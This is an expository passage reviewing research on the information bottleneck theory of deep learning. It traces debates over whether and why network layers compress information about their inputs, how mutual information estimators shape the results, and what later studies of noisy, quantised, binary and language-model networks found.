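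Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the training 50 times, with new random weights and a new random selection of training patterns each time. When they trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers near the output initially held little information about the label. During the first few hundred epochs, which they called the fitting phase, I(T;Y) rose in every layer. From about epoch 350, I(X;T) fell slowly in a compression phase that took up most of the 10,000 epochs. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended at nearby points, close to the best possible curve. In the deeper networks, however, a first hidden layer with 12 neurons kept nearly all the information about both input and label.

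Even in the original experiment, compression did not always help. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the layers' information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this overfitting largely to compression.

### A proposed cause and a proposed benefit

The measurements show that I(X;T) fell in these networks. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also proposed a cause for the fall and a benefit from it, and either proposal could be wrong even if the measurements are right.

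Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute compression to noise in the gradients. Early in training, different batches produce similar gradients, so the average gradient is large compared with the variation between batches. They call this the drift phase. Once the training error is small, the average gradient is close to zero and smaller than the variation, so the weights move almost at random. They call this the diffusion phase, and in their experiments it began at about the same epoch as compression.

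They argued that diffusion spreads the weights as widely as a low training error allows. This should maximize H(X|T), the uncertainty about which input produced a given activation. Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) should fall as H(X|T) grows. Schwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, adds that changing the batch size shifted the starts of diffusion and compression together, in a roughly linear relationship. Both could still have a common cause, such as the training error levelling off.

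Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the same idea to explain why deep networks learn faster. The number of diffusion steps grows exponentially with the amount of compression. In suitable units, compressing by 6 in a single layer takes about e⁶ ≈ 403 steps, while compressing by 2 in each of three layers takes about 3e² ≈ 22. In their experiments, the output layer of a network with six hidden layers contained all the relevant information within 400 epochs, while a network with one hidden layer still did poorly after 10,000. This result is consistent with the explanation but is a weak test of it, because adding layers changes much more than diffusion.

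The proposed benefit of compression is better generalisation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that they believed compression to be "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. According to later work that the thesis describes, compressing the input by M bits is equivalent to having 2ᴹ times as many training examples.

### Tanh networks and ReLU networks

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested whether the compression phase occurs, what causes it and whether it helps. They reproduced the two phases with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code, then replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers. Because ReLU activations have no upper limit, they divided the range up to the largest activation seen during all of training into 100 equal intervals. In the ReLU layers, the measured I(X;T) only rose, with no sign of compression.

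Saxe and colleagues found the same contrast when they replaced the intervals with an estimator that adds Gaussian noise to the activations, and with one based on the distances between neighbouring representations. Networks using softsign, which flattens on both sides more gradually than tanh, compressed modestly. Networks using softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, did not compress, and neither did larger ReLU networks trained on MNIST. The paper is inconsistent about tanh on MNIST. Its main text reports compression, but a figure caption reports it only in the output layer.

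To explain the difference, Saxe and colleagues studied a single hidden neuron. Its input X is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and its activation is f(wX), where w is its weight. They sorted the activation into intervals, with pᵢ as the probability of interval i, and calculated

I(X;T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For tanh with 30 intervals, the information rose and then fell as w grew. Coarser intervals, each half a unit wide, can show why. Four of them cover tanh's output range, from −1 to 1, and ReLU has as many as it takes to cover its outputs.

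| Weight w | Bits with tanh | Bits with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 5.33 |

With a small weight, all the tanh activations are close to zero, and the intervals show only whether the input was positive or negative. With a weight near 1, the activations spread evenly over the four intervals. With a large weight, almost every activation is close to −1 or 1, so the intervals again show only the sign. The neuron has not merged any inputs, since tanh(wX) is different for every X. ReLU activations keep spreading into new intervals as the weight grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

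Weights usually start small and have to grow during training before a tanh network can compute anything far from linear. Saxe and colleagues found that activations in the last three layers of their tanh network piled up in the outermost intervals during training. When they instead spaced the intervals evenly over the neuron's total input, before tanh is applied, which makes the intervals very narrow for activations near −1 and 1, most layers of the same kind of network no longer compressed. With intervals as fine as the computer's number format allows, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training.

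### Training without noise

Saxe and colleagues then removed the proposed cause of compression, the noise from random batches, by training some networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from the whole training set. The tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with random batches, and the ReLU networks did not compress with either method.

They also found the change from drift to diffusion in ReLU and linear networks that did not compress. The change occurs because the average gradient approaches zero near a minimum of the loss, while the gradients for individual examples still point in different directions. It is therefore common in training and does not explain compression.

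Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random batches make the weights differ between training runs, but H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input in a network with fixed weights. There is no general reason for more variation between runs to increase the uncertainty within each network.

### Generalisation and compression

To test the proposed benefit, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks on data from another linear network with some noise added to its outputs. This set-up lets them calculate the error on new data exactly. To obtain a finite mutual information, they assumed that Gaussian noise with variance σ² was added to the hidden layer, although the network they trained had no such noise. For one hidden neuron with weight w and a standard normal input, the result is

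I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

In a linear network, the mutual information between the input and the hidden layer rises whenever the weight grows. None of the linear networks compressed, although some generalised well and others overfitted badly. In another experiment, tanh networks trained on 30% of the 4,096 patterns overfitted modestly while continuing to compress. Networks can therefore generalise well or overfit, with or without compression.

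| | Good performance on new data | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Tanh network in the original set-up | Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns |
| No compression | ReLU network; linear network | Linear network with the number of examples matched to its size |

Saxe and colleagues also point out that networks that compute the same function can have different measured information. The two networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) from the previous section both return their input unchanged, so they generalise identically. With σ² = 1, the formula gives 0.5 bits for the first and 3.33 bits for the second, so measured information alone cannot determine how well a network generalises.

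A network may still need to ignore part of its input. In a further experiment, a linear network received 30 inputs that were relevant to the task and 70 that were pure noise. Its total information about the input, I(X;T), rose during training, but its information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. This is consistent with part of the original intuition, that learning removes irrelevant information, but the removal is not visible in the total I(X;T).

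### The reply about estimation

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby publicly contested the findings on OpenReview, the website where the ICLR conference posts submissions and reviews, before the conference published the paper. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, Tishby still credited noisy gradients, the proposed cause of compression, with making networks optimal.

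The reply in the thesis focuses on how Saxe and colleagues estimated information in ReLU networks. They used the same set of intervals for every layer and epoch, and one fixed noise level in the noise-based estimates. Because ReLU activations vary so much in size, these choices mix the state of one layer with unrelated facts about the others, according to the thesis. The thesis also lists several studies that found compression in ReLU networks using other estimators. The reply does not discuss the full-batch experiment.

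In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) tested the objection about intervals on the same 12-bit task, using a network with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. The largest ReLU activations differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. When the same range is used for all layers and epochs, a layer's activations can all be small enough to fall into the lowest interval, so changes in them go undetected.

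Chelombiev and colleagues therefore chose new intervals for every layer at every epoch, so that each interval contained the same number of distinct activation values. For the noise-based estimator, they scaled the noise to each layer's largest activation. Both adaptive methods showed compression in the hidden layers of one ReLU network where the fixed methods showed none.

Other ReLU networks behaved differently, even with adaptive intervals. Across 50 random initialisations, some networks compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and in others I(X;T) barely changed. On average, they showed no clear fitting or compression. Tanh networks compressed most, but networks using some activation functions without an upper limit, such as ELU and Swish, also compressed on average. Penalising large weights made ReLU networks compress strongly.

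These results support the objection but do not restore the original account. Chelombiev and colleagues gave each network a compression score based on how far I(X;T) had fallen from its highest value by the end of training. The score correlated significantly with accuracy for the output layer but not for the hidden layers.

The adaptive intervals also measure something different from the fixed ones. With four equally filled intervals, the single tanh neuron in the earlier table would have 2 bits at every weight, as long as its activations remained distinct, so the rise and fall would disappear. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, notes that such intervals are narrowest where activations accumulate, which makes the results particularly difficult to interpret.

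### Larger convolutional networks

The 12-bit task is tiny, so it matters whether compression also appears in networks trained on real images. Geiger reviewed 20 studies, several of them on convolutional networks, and found no common pattern.

Darlow and Storkey trained a ResNet on photographs and estimated I(X;T) from how well a second network could reconstruct the image from a layer. They found compression late in training, and it was stronger in the early layers. As training went on, the reconstructions varied more in features that did not matter for the class. Jónsson and colleagues used a different neural estimator on VGG16 and found that deep layers compressed from the first epoch, while early layers compressed little or not at all. Since the networks, data and estimators all differed, the two results cannot show which layers generally compress first.

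In other convolutional networks, I(X;T) hardly changed. Even when Goldfeld and colleagues sorted each activation into only two intervals, almost every image had its own list of interval numbers, because a layer has so many neurons that two images rarely agree on all of them. The estimate then stays at the logarithm of the number of images, whatever training does to the layer. Wickstrøm and colleagues, using an estimator based on similarities between representations, found compression only in the output layer of a small convolutional network, but in VGG16 they also found it in deeper hidden layers.

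Penalties during training also matter for larger networks. Kirsch and colleagues added noise to the representation in an 18-layer ResNet and found a separate compression phase when they mildly penalised large or spread-out representations, but apparently none without the penalty. The compression they found probably came from the penalty and not from gradient descent alone.

### Which claims survived

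The fitting phase held up best. Most of the studies in Geiger's review found that I(T;Y) rose during training. For a classifier that learns its task, this is almost unavoidable. If M classes are equally likely and the network is right with probability P, Fano's inequality requires every layer to satisfy

I(T;Y) ≥ P log₂ M − h(P)

where h(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. With ten classes and 96.93% accuracy, the minimum is about 3 bits. Yet Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi estimated only about 1 bit in the last layer of an MNIST network for which they reported that accuracy. Even for the better-behaved of the two quantities, an estimate can be far below the true value.

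The full-batch experiment contradicted the claim that compression requires noisy gradients, but the training algorithm may still affect how much a network compresses. Geiger cites a comparison in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than Adam did. Both algorithms normally use random batches, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

Compression in the hidden layers also failed as a general explanation of generalisation. Six of the studies in Geiger's table argue against a causal link, and in 2020 Geiger found the evidence against one more convincing than the evidence for it. Some image classifiers perform very well even though they are invertible by design, which means that every hidden layer keeps all the information about the input. The thesis suggests that these networks separate relevant from irrelevant information and discard the irrelevant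 part only in the final classification step. That may be true, but it would still mean that the hidden layers need not compress.

The link between accuracy and compression in the output layer has more support. Cheng and colleagues also found it in VGG16. Geiger's explanation is that as a network becomes more confident, its class probabilities approach 0 or 1 and fall into fewer intervals. This compression may therefore be a sign of successful learning rather than its cause.

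Whether the hidden layers of ReLU networks compressed depended largely on the estimator, since Chelombiev and colleagues could make compression appear in the same network by changing the binning intervals. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen also confirm in *Information Bottleneck* that different ways of binning change the qualitative result. But the estimator doesn't explain all the variation, because the activation function, the initial weights and penalties on the weights all changed whether I(X;T) fell even when the estimator was held fixed.

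Geiger argues that a fall in the estimate usually has a geometric explanation. Inputs of the same class may have moved closer together in the hidden layer, or all the activations may have shrunk compared with the intervals or the added noise. Both are real changes in the representation, but either can happen while the layer still distinguishes every input.

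## What mutual information measures in a network without noise

Geiger's geometric explanation concerns the estimates of mutual information. In the tanh networks behind the original two-phase result, the true values could not have fallen with the estimates. These networks are deterministic, and their true I(X;T) is either infinite or constant for almost any weights that training could produce.

### Infinite or constant

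Suppose X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a single neuron computes T = tanh(wX), with w > 0. Tanh is strictly increasing, so each activation comes from exactly one input, and the exact value of T determines every binary digit of X. Each digit carries 1 bit of information and there are infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is infinite.

I(X;T) can be infinite even when a neuron discards part of its input. A neuron with two inputs that computes tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) has the same activation at every point on a line where w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is constant, so it loses the position along that line. But the activation still determines the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to infinite precision. I(X;T) is therefore infinite both for a layer that keeps the whole input and for one that drops a dimension of it.

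Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that this happens in wide and narrow layers alike, for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem requires inputs that vary continuously, at least in part, and an activation function whose slope either is continuous and strictly positive or stays between two positive limits. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, such as setting all the weights to zero, but weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being one.

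Experiments usually avoid the infinity by treating the dataset as the whole population, so that each of its N inputs has probability 1/N. I(X;T) can then be at most log₂ N, and in a tanh network it almost always equals that maximum. Two different inputs x and x′ give a first-layer neuron the same weighted sum only if w·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume in the space of possible weights. The 4,096 inputs of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task make about 8.4 million pairs, and that many hyperplanes together still have no volume. Random weights therefore keep every pair distinct, tanh preserves the difference, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

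Every layer of such a network contains 12 bits of information about the input and all the information the input has about the label. If the information plane showed true values, all the layers would stay at the same point throughout training.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) tracked the binned estimates for the original tanh network through training, using smaller and smaller bins. As the bins shrank, the curves approached ln 4096, or about 8.3 nats (12 bits). Since the true value is constant, the rises and falls in the coarser curves must come from the binning.

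### Where ReLU differs

A ReLU neuron gives every negative total the same activation, so it can merge inputs completely. Amjad and Geiger illustrate the consequences with a network of two ReLU neurons that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − b)

The output is 0 up to x = a, rises steadily to b at x = a + b, and stays there. Suppose half the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, no input falls on the slope. The output is 0 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, so I(X;T) is exactly 1 bit. Moving a to 0.25 changes nothing. But with a = 0.1, the inputs between 0.1 and 0.2 fall on the slope and each has a different output, so I(X;T) becomes infinite.

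The true mutual information can be finite in a ReLU network and can change during training, but only in jumps. For a finite dataset, it changes only when the network starts or stops mapping two inputs to the same representation. Between jumps its gradient is zero, so gradient descent cannot minimise the information bottleneck objective directly in a deterministic network. Methods that train networks with this objective use approximations or add noise.

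In practice, few ReLU layers merge many inputs. Two inputs merge only if every neuron has the same activation for both, which usually requires every neuron to output zero for both. That can happen in a layer of three neurons but is unlikely in a layer of a thousand. Geiger concludes that most networks keep all the inputs of a dataset distinct.

### Four inputs and one neuron

Goldfeld and colleagues use a tanh neuron with four equally likely inputs to show what the estimates track. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. During training, the bias settled at about −2.3w, where w is the weight. The neuron then computes tanh(w(x − 2.3)), whose steep part lies between the two classes.

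For any weight other than zero, the four activations differ, so the true I(X;T) is 2 bits. An observer who sees only whether the activation is positive can separate the input 3 from the other three but cannot tell those three apart. The measured information is then

−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.81 bits

The table shows how two estimates change as a weight grows. One sorts the activations into intervals 0.1 wide, and the other adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

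| Weight w | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | True bits | Bits with intervals | Bits with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.005, −0.003, −0.001, 0.001 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.485, −0.319, −0.129, 0.070 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −0.99995, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 5 | three within 0.00001 of −1, and 0.998 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Both estimates rise and then fall because the activations begin close together, spread out, and then gather again near −1. The binned estimate for Saxe and colleagues' single tanh neuron also rises and then falls.

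A computer's limited precision can still lose some information. With w = 5, the activations for −3 and −1 differ by about 10⁻¹⁴, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round both to −1, so the computed neuron would hold 1.5 bits. This loss is real, because no later layer could recover the difference, but it is far smaller than the losses that coarse bins suggest.

When Goldfeld and colleagues trained the neuron with noise of 0.01, the information dipped after about 1,000 steps and again after about 10,000, as first one and then another of the three activations merged with its neighbour. With much stronger noise, the information only rose. The stronger noise hid the differences among the three inputs from the start, so there was no information about those differences to lose, and the only visible change was the separation of the two classes. Whether the same neuron shows compression therefore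 depends on the noise level.

### Noise in every hidden neuron

To obtain a meaningful quantity, Goldfeld and colleagues made the noise part of the network. In their noisy networks, a hidden layer holds

T = f(previous layer) + Z

where f is the layer's usual calculation and Z is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every neuron. The noise passes on to later layers, during training as well as measurement, so a distinction that it drowns is lost to the rest of the network. By contrast, Saxe and colleagues added noise only when they measured a finished representation, and their networks never encountered it.

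The mutual information is now finite, and it splits into two entropies:

I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X)

Here h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. To estimate h(T), Goldfeld and colleagues send many inputs through the network, record the layer's values before its own noise is added, and center a Gaussian of width σ on each. They then compute the entropy of this mixture by random sampling. To estimate h(T|X), they send the same input through repeatedly, with new noise in the earlier layers each time, and build a mixture for that input alone. They average the entropies of these mixtures over the inputs to get h(T|X).

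They also proved a limit on the average error. For a layer of d tanh neurons and n samples, it is at most

(8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n)

where c is a constant. The first term grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and no estimator can avoid exponential growth in the number of samples needed. To guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the range on one of their plots, the formula demands 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, because more made no visible difference. That is reasonable evidence but weaker than the guarantee. As their own appendix warns, estimates can agree with one another and still share the same bias.

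To test whether such a network resembles an ordinary one, Goldfeld and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with different noise levels and averaged the number of errors on 10,000 held-out digits over eight runs.

| Training | Errors |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 |
| Noise 0.05 | 50 |
| Noise 0.1 | 51 |
| Noise 0.2 | 86 |
| Noise 0.5 | 2,200 |

The hidden representations also stayed similar to those of the network without noise, as long as the noise was small. But the researchers switched the noise off for this test, so the counts show only that training with mild noise leads to equally good weights, not whether the network works equally well while the noise is on.

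### Compression follows clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues then repeated the 12-bit experiment with noise of 0.005. The tanh network reached 97% accuracy on new patterns, and its deeper layers did compress. The fifth layer has three neurons, so each representation can be drawn as a point in a cube. At first, the information rose while the representations spread out along a curve. From around epoch 80 they began to cluster and the information dropped, then dropped further as tanh pushed them into opposite corners of the cube. Each cluster consisted mostly of inputs from one class.

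To test whether clustering caused the fall, the researchers trained the network again with a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal, meaning of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The penalty prevents the large weights that drive tanh neurons to their limits. Most neurons stopped saturating, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Accuracy was 98%, slightly higher than before.

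In the network without the penalty, the loss on new patterns began to rise at about epoch 3,200 and kept rising while the fourth and fifth layers compressed. The network with the penalty showed neither compression nor a rise in the loss. This is the opposite of what the compression account of generalisation predicts, but a single pair of networks is not enough to settle the question, particularly since the penalty could have improved generalisation in some other way.

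Compression also occurred without saturation. A version of the network without activation functions compressed by forming clusters and projecting the data into fewer dimensions, though it reached only 89% accuracy. ReLU networks showed almost no compression. Many of their activations gathered at zero, but the positive ones kept spreading, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

The link between clustering and compression also has limits. When the researchers doubled the noise to 0.01, the tanh network still clustered and saturated but compressed only mildly. The noise had already blurred together the inputs within each class, so moving them closer reduced the mutual information only slightly.

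The researchers also looked for clustering in the MNIST network without noise. The binned information of whole layers barely changed because almost every image had its own pattern of bins, but the binned entropy of individual neurons in the third layer gradually fell. The distances between images also showed a change that does not appear in the information plane. After only one epoch, images of the same digit were clearly closer together than images of different digits in the two fully connected layers, though the two sets of distances still overlapped heavily in the two convolutional layers.

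### The length scale in the estimate

Every one of these estimates depends on a length. For bins, it is the width of an interval, and for added noise, it is the noise level. Geiger makes this explicit for the noise-based estimator that Saxe and colleagues used. One of its two bounds on the information is

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σ²)]

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the representations of inputs i and j. The network enters the formula only through these distances. If all the representations coincide, the result is 0. If they are all far apart compared with σ, it is ln N. If they form K tight clusters of equal size, far from one another, it is ln K.

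Binned estimates behave similarly. *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis* (2021) uses two kinds of bins to separate two kinds of geometric compression. With bins of a fixed width, 0.5 in its experiments, the estimate can fall because the whole cloud of representations shrinks. With bins that are always a tenth of a neuron's current range, a uniform change of scale doesn't affect the estimate, which falls when the representations bunch together within that range.

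The experiments used MNIST networks with a hidden layer of two neurons, whose activations can be plotted directly. With weight decay, the cloud of points in this layer shrank during training from about 47 by 69 units to about 7 by 7, and measuring with fixed intervals showed compression. Without weight decay, the cloud in the plotted example grew from about 45 by 36 units to 88 by 116, and there was no compression. Yet the networks reached nearly the same accuracy on new digits, 96.6% with weight decay and 96.4% without.

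Extreme weight decay produced the greatest possible compression. All the images fell into a single bin, so the estimated mutual information was 0 bits, and accuracy was about 11%, roughly the same as guessing.

Since the estimates are not the true values, they need not obey the data processing inequality. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of two neurons fed a layer of twelve, and the binned information about the input was higher in the later layer throughout training. The true information cannot increase from one layer to the next, but twelve neurons have many more possible lists of bin numbers than two, so they can separate more inputs at the same bin width. Geiger also argues that information planes made with different estimators cannot contradict each other, because the estimators measure different quantities even though the axes have the same labels.

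The plots can still be useful as a summary of geometry. In an MNIST network that overfitted, the binned information about the label in the second layer rose to 3.26 bits and then fell to 3.14, while accuracy on new digits fell from 93% to 90%. The fall in information reflected that the classes were becoming harder to separate. An accuracy curve would also have shown the decline, but the plot shows what happens in a particular layer.

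### What an invertible change leaves alone

Invertible changes to a layer can alter the distances between its representations but leave the true I(X;T) and I(T;Y) unchanged. This was part of the appeal of the information plane, which seemed to offer a description of hidden layers that did not depend on how a network arranges its representations.

In deterministic tanh networks, the true mutual information is independent of geometry but does not change during training. The binned quantity does change, because it measures geometry. Information planes of these networks therefore mostly reduce the distances within a layer to one number, and do not provide an account of learning separate from tiles, distances and clusters.

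This independence would be a drawback even if the true values were easy to obtain. Amjad and Geiger compare networks whose inputs come from four separate regions that alternate between two classes. One network's output is below ½ for the first class and above ½ for the second, so a single threshold separates them. Another network's output leaves the classes interleaved and needs a more complicated decision rule. The two outputs still hold equal information about the input and the label, as long as they keep the same inputs distinct. If the interleaved output varies continuously, a threshold at ½ can extract 0 bits about the label from it, compared with 1 bit from the first output.

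Networks with equal mutual information can also differ in robustness. Amjad and Geiger describe two such networks, each with a single neuron. One adds the two components of its input, while the other uses only the component that separates the classes more reliably. The network that adds them misclassifies a slightly distorted input that the other classifies correctly.

Since later layers have to be able to use what a layer holds, some researchers measure what a specified decoder can extract instead.

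### Networks that already contain noise

Some ordinary training methods make a network random without noise added for measurement. The best known is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at every training step. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that I(X;T) stays infinite under ordinary dropout, given continuous inputs and the activation functions of Amjad and Geiger's theorem. There is always some chance that dropout leaves every neuron on, and in that case the activations again carry infinitely many digits.

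Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that I(X;T) is then finite for ReLU networks whose inputs have a bounded range and a bounded probability density. The noise scales with the activations, so I(X;T) doesn't fall merely because the activations shrink. For LeNet, a small image classifier, the resulting information plane clearly showed compression, while a binned plane for the same layer did not. The researchers took this as a strong sign that a compression phase occurs in such networks, but not as confirmation of the information bottleneck account as a whole.

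More recent work complicates the link between information and clustering. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, compared the two in about 500 trained models with eight architectures, including convolutional networks and a small transformer for news articles. Half of the set-ups used Gaussian dropout, and the other half used a training method in which the network learns how much noise to add for each input. The researchers measured clustering by dividing the average variance within two classes by the squared distance between their centres, then averaging over all pairs of classes. A low score means tight, well-separated clusters.

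If low information meant tight clusters, the two measures would rise and fall together. Instead, models with tighter clusters tended to have more information about the input. The rank correlation between information and the clustering score was −0.75 on training data for the models that learned their noise, and −0.46 for those with dropout. (A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, and runs from −1 to 1.)

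Reducing the noise can tighten a layer's clusters and increase its information at the same time. Suppose two classes lie 10 units apart on a line, and each contains two equally likely inputs 0.1 units apart. With noise of 10, the classes overlap, the clusters are loose and the layer has less than 0.2 bits of information. With noise of 0.001, all four inputs are distinguishable, so the layer has 2 bits, and the clusters are very tight.

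These results show that the rule "less information means tighter clusters" does not extend to comparisons between finished networks, especially when the noise differs. Even the sign of the correlation can change, as it did across three dropout set-ups (−0.54, 0.27 and 0.37). The researchers suspect that how well a model generalises affects both measures, but they did not test whether it does. The findings do not overturn those of Goldfeld and colleagues, who held the noise fixed and followed individual networks through training.

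### Quantised networks

Restricting the activations themselves also gives a finite quantity. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks with 8-bit activations, so each activation takes one of 256 values. After each layer, the program rounds the activations to evenly spaced values between the layer's smallest and largest, then passes the rounded numbers on. The backward pass uses unrounded numbers. If rounding gives two inputs the same activations in a layer, later layers can't distinguish them either, whereas ordinary binning removes the difference only from the researcher's measurement.

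On the 12-bit task, with 50 runs for each activation function, the output layer of both the tanh and ReLU networks first gained information about the label and later compressed. In the tanh network, the last hidden layer also compressed, but the earlier hidden layers stayed almost constant. In the ReLU network, no hidden layer showed a compression phase. The results are exact for this task because the 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs.

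This supports part of the original finding, since some compression in tanh networks is real when the network works at low precision. It also supports Saxe and colleagues' observation about ReLU. But geometry still affects the result, because inputs merge when their activations are close enough to round to the same value.

The method also becomes less informative as layers get wider. For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues had to use a hidden layer of only two neurons to get a plot that changed at all. That network showed small compression phases around epoch 1,500 and reached about 90% accuracy. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, but all their layers except the last kept almost every image distinct, so those layers could not be told apart on the plot. On the 12-bit task, the layers separated more clearly with 4-bit activations, but the networks fitted the data less well.

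### Binary networks and the number of samples

The simplest restriction is to let each neuron hold only 0 or 1. A layer of d neurons then has at most 2ᵈ patterns, so I(X;T) is at most d bits. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, first asked how many neurons a layer can have before the estimate becomes unreliable.

The standard estimate counts how often each pattern occurs among N samples and puts these frequencies into the entropy formula. With K possible patterns, it needs on the order of K²/(log K)² samples to work well. Using base-2 logarithms, that is about 330 samples for seven neurons, 1,000 for eight and 10,500 for ten. These figures are rough because the theory doesn't specify the constant factor. Nothnagel and Geiger accept the estimate for up to about seven neurons with the roughly 800 validation patterns of the 12-bit task, and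 up to about ten with the 10,000 test images of MNIST.

The estimate saturates in wider layers. If 20 neurons behave like independent fair coin flips, their true entropy is 20 bits. But with 1,000 samples, almost every sample has its own pattern, so the estimate is close to log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. It would be about the same for 30 neurons or 300. An estimate that stays near log₂ N, where N is the number of samples, therefore gives no useful information about the layer.

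Nothnagel and Geiger apply this test to earlier work. One study of binary networks used layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns, but had at most 60,000 images. For the 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, a layer of eight neurons has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns and would need around 10³⁵ samples. This objection matters for MNIST, where the images are a sample from a much larger population, but it matters little for the 12-bit task, where Lorenzen and colleagues measured every possible input and had no need to estimate.

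### Compression and accuracy in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 binary networks for 3,000 epochs, with three runs for each of 125 set-ups. They used the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Only the activations of the fully connected hidden layers were binary, and the weights were ordinary numbers. They measured only layers narrow enough for a reliable estimate, with a few exceptions on the 12-bit task.

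The compression score was the fall from the highest value of I(X;T) to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. It was at least 25% in a large majority of the networks. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, I(X;T) for the last hidden layer ended slightly above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had nearly collapsed to one pattern for each digit.

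The score does not quite measure the compression phase of the original account, because it is positive whenever the final information is below the maximum, even if the information is rising again at the end. In the three networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, the maximum came at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that the starting weights explain the difference. With small random weights, a tanh network's activations are near zero and fill only a few bins, while a binary network's activations form varied patterns of 0s and 1s, which have high entropy.

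Geiger reviews an earlier result that fits the role of the starting point. Nguyen and Choi trained binary networks in which each neuron takes the value 1 with a probability that depends on its total. They could calculate the mutual information exactly, and on the 12-bit task it rose throughout training, with no compression. When the initial weights are small, each neuron takes the value 1 with a probability close to one half, whatever the input, so the mutual information starts near zero and has little room to fall.

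Nothnagel and Geiger compared the final I(X;T) with accuracy on held-out data within each group of networks. A negative correlation means that networks with more compressed layers tended to be more accurate. The table gives results for the last hidden layer in six groups.

| Data | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 12-bit task | Hidden layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 neurons | 0.55 |
| MNIST | Hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.76 |
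| MNIST | Hourglass, with a narrow layer in the middle | 0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Hidden layers of 50, 10 and 10 neurons | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, then layers of 120, 84 and 10 neurons | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, then layers of varying width | 0.49 |

Of the 19 correlations in the full set, 12 are positive and statistically significant, four are negative and significant, and three are not significant. If anything, compression went with worse accuracy more often than with better. The middle layer of the hourglass networks ranged from 2 to 10 neurons, and a layer of two neurons limits both the information and the accuracy, which explains some of the positive correlations.

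Nothnagel and Geiger give a more general reason for the mixed signs. A layer can lose information because the network has discarded irrelevant detail, or because it has failed to learn something it needs, as happens with too much weight decay. I(X;T) falls in both cases, so a low value doesn't show whether the network has found the relevant features or missed them.

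## Compression measured across language-model pretraining

Nothnagel and Geiger's estimates were reliable only for layers of up to about ten neurons. Each layer of a large language model has thousands, and binning them all would take far too much memory. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used a less computationally demanding estimator to follow language models through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text. They report an expansion followed by a compression, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did for small networks, and argue that language models learn by discarding what they don't need for prediction.

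### The soft-entropy estimator

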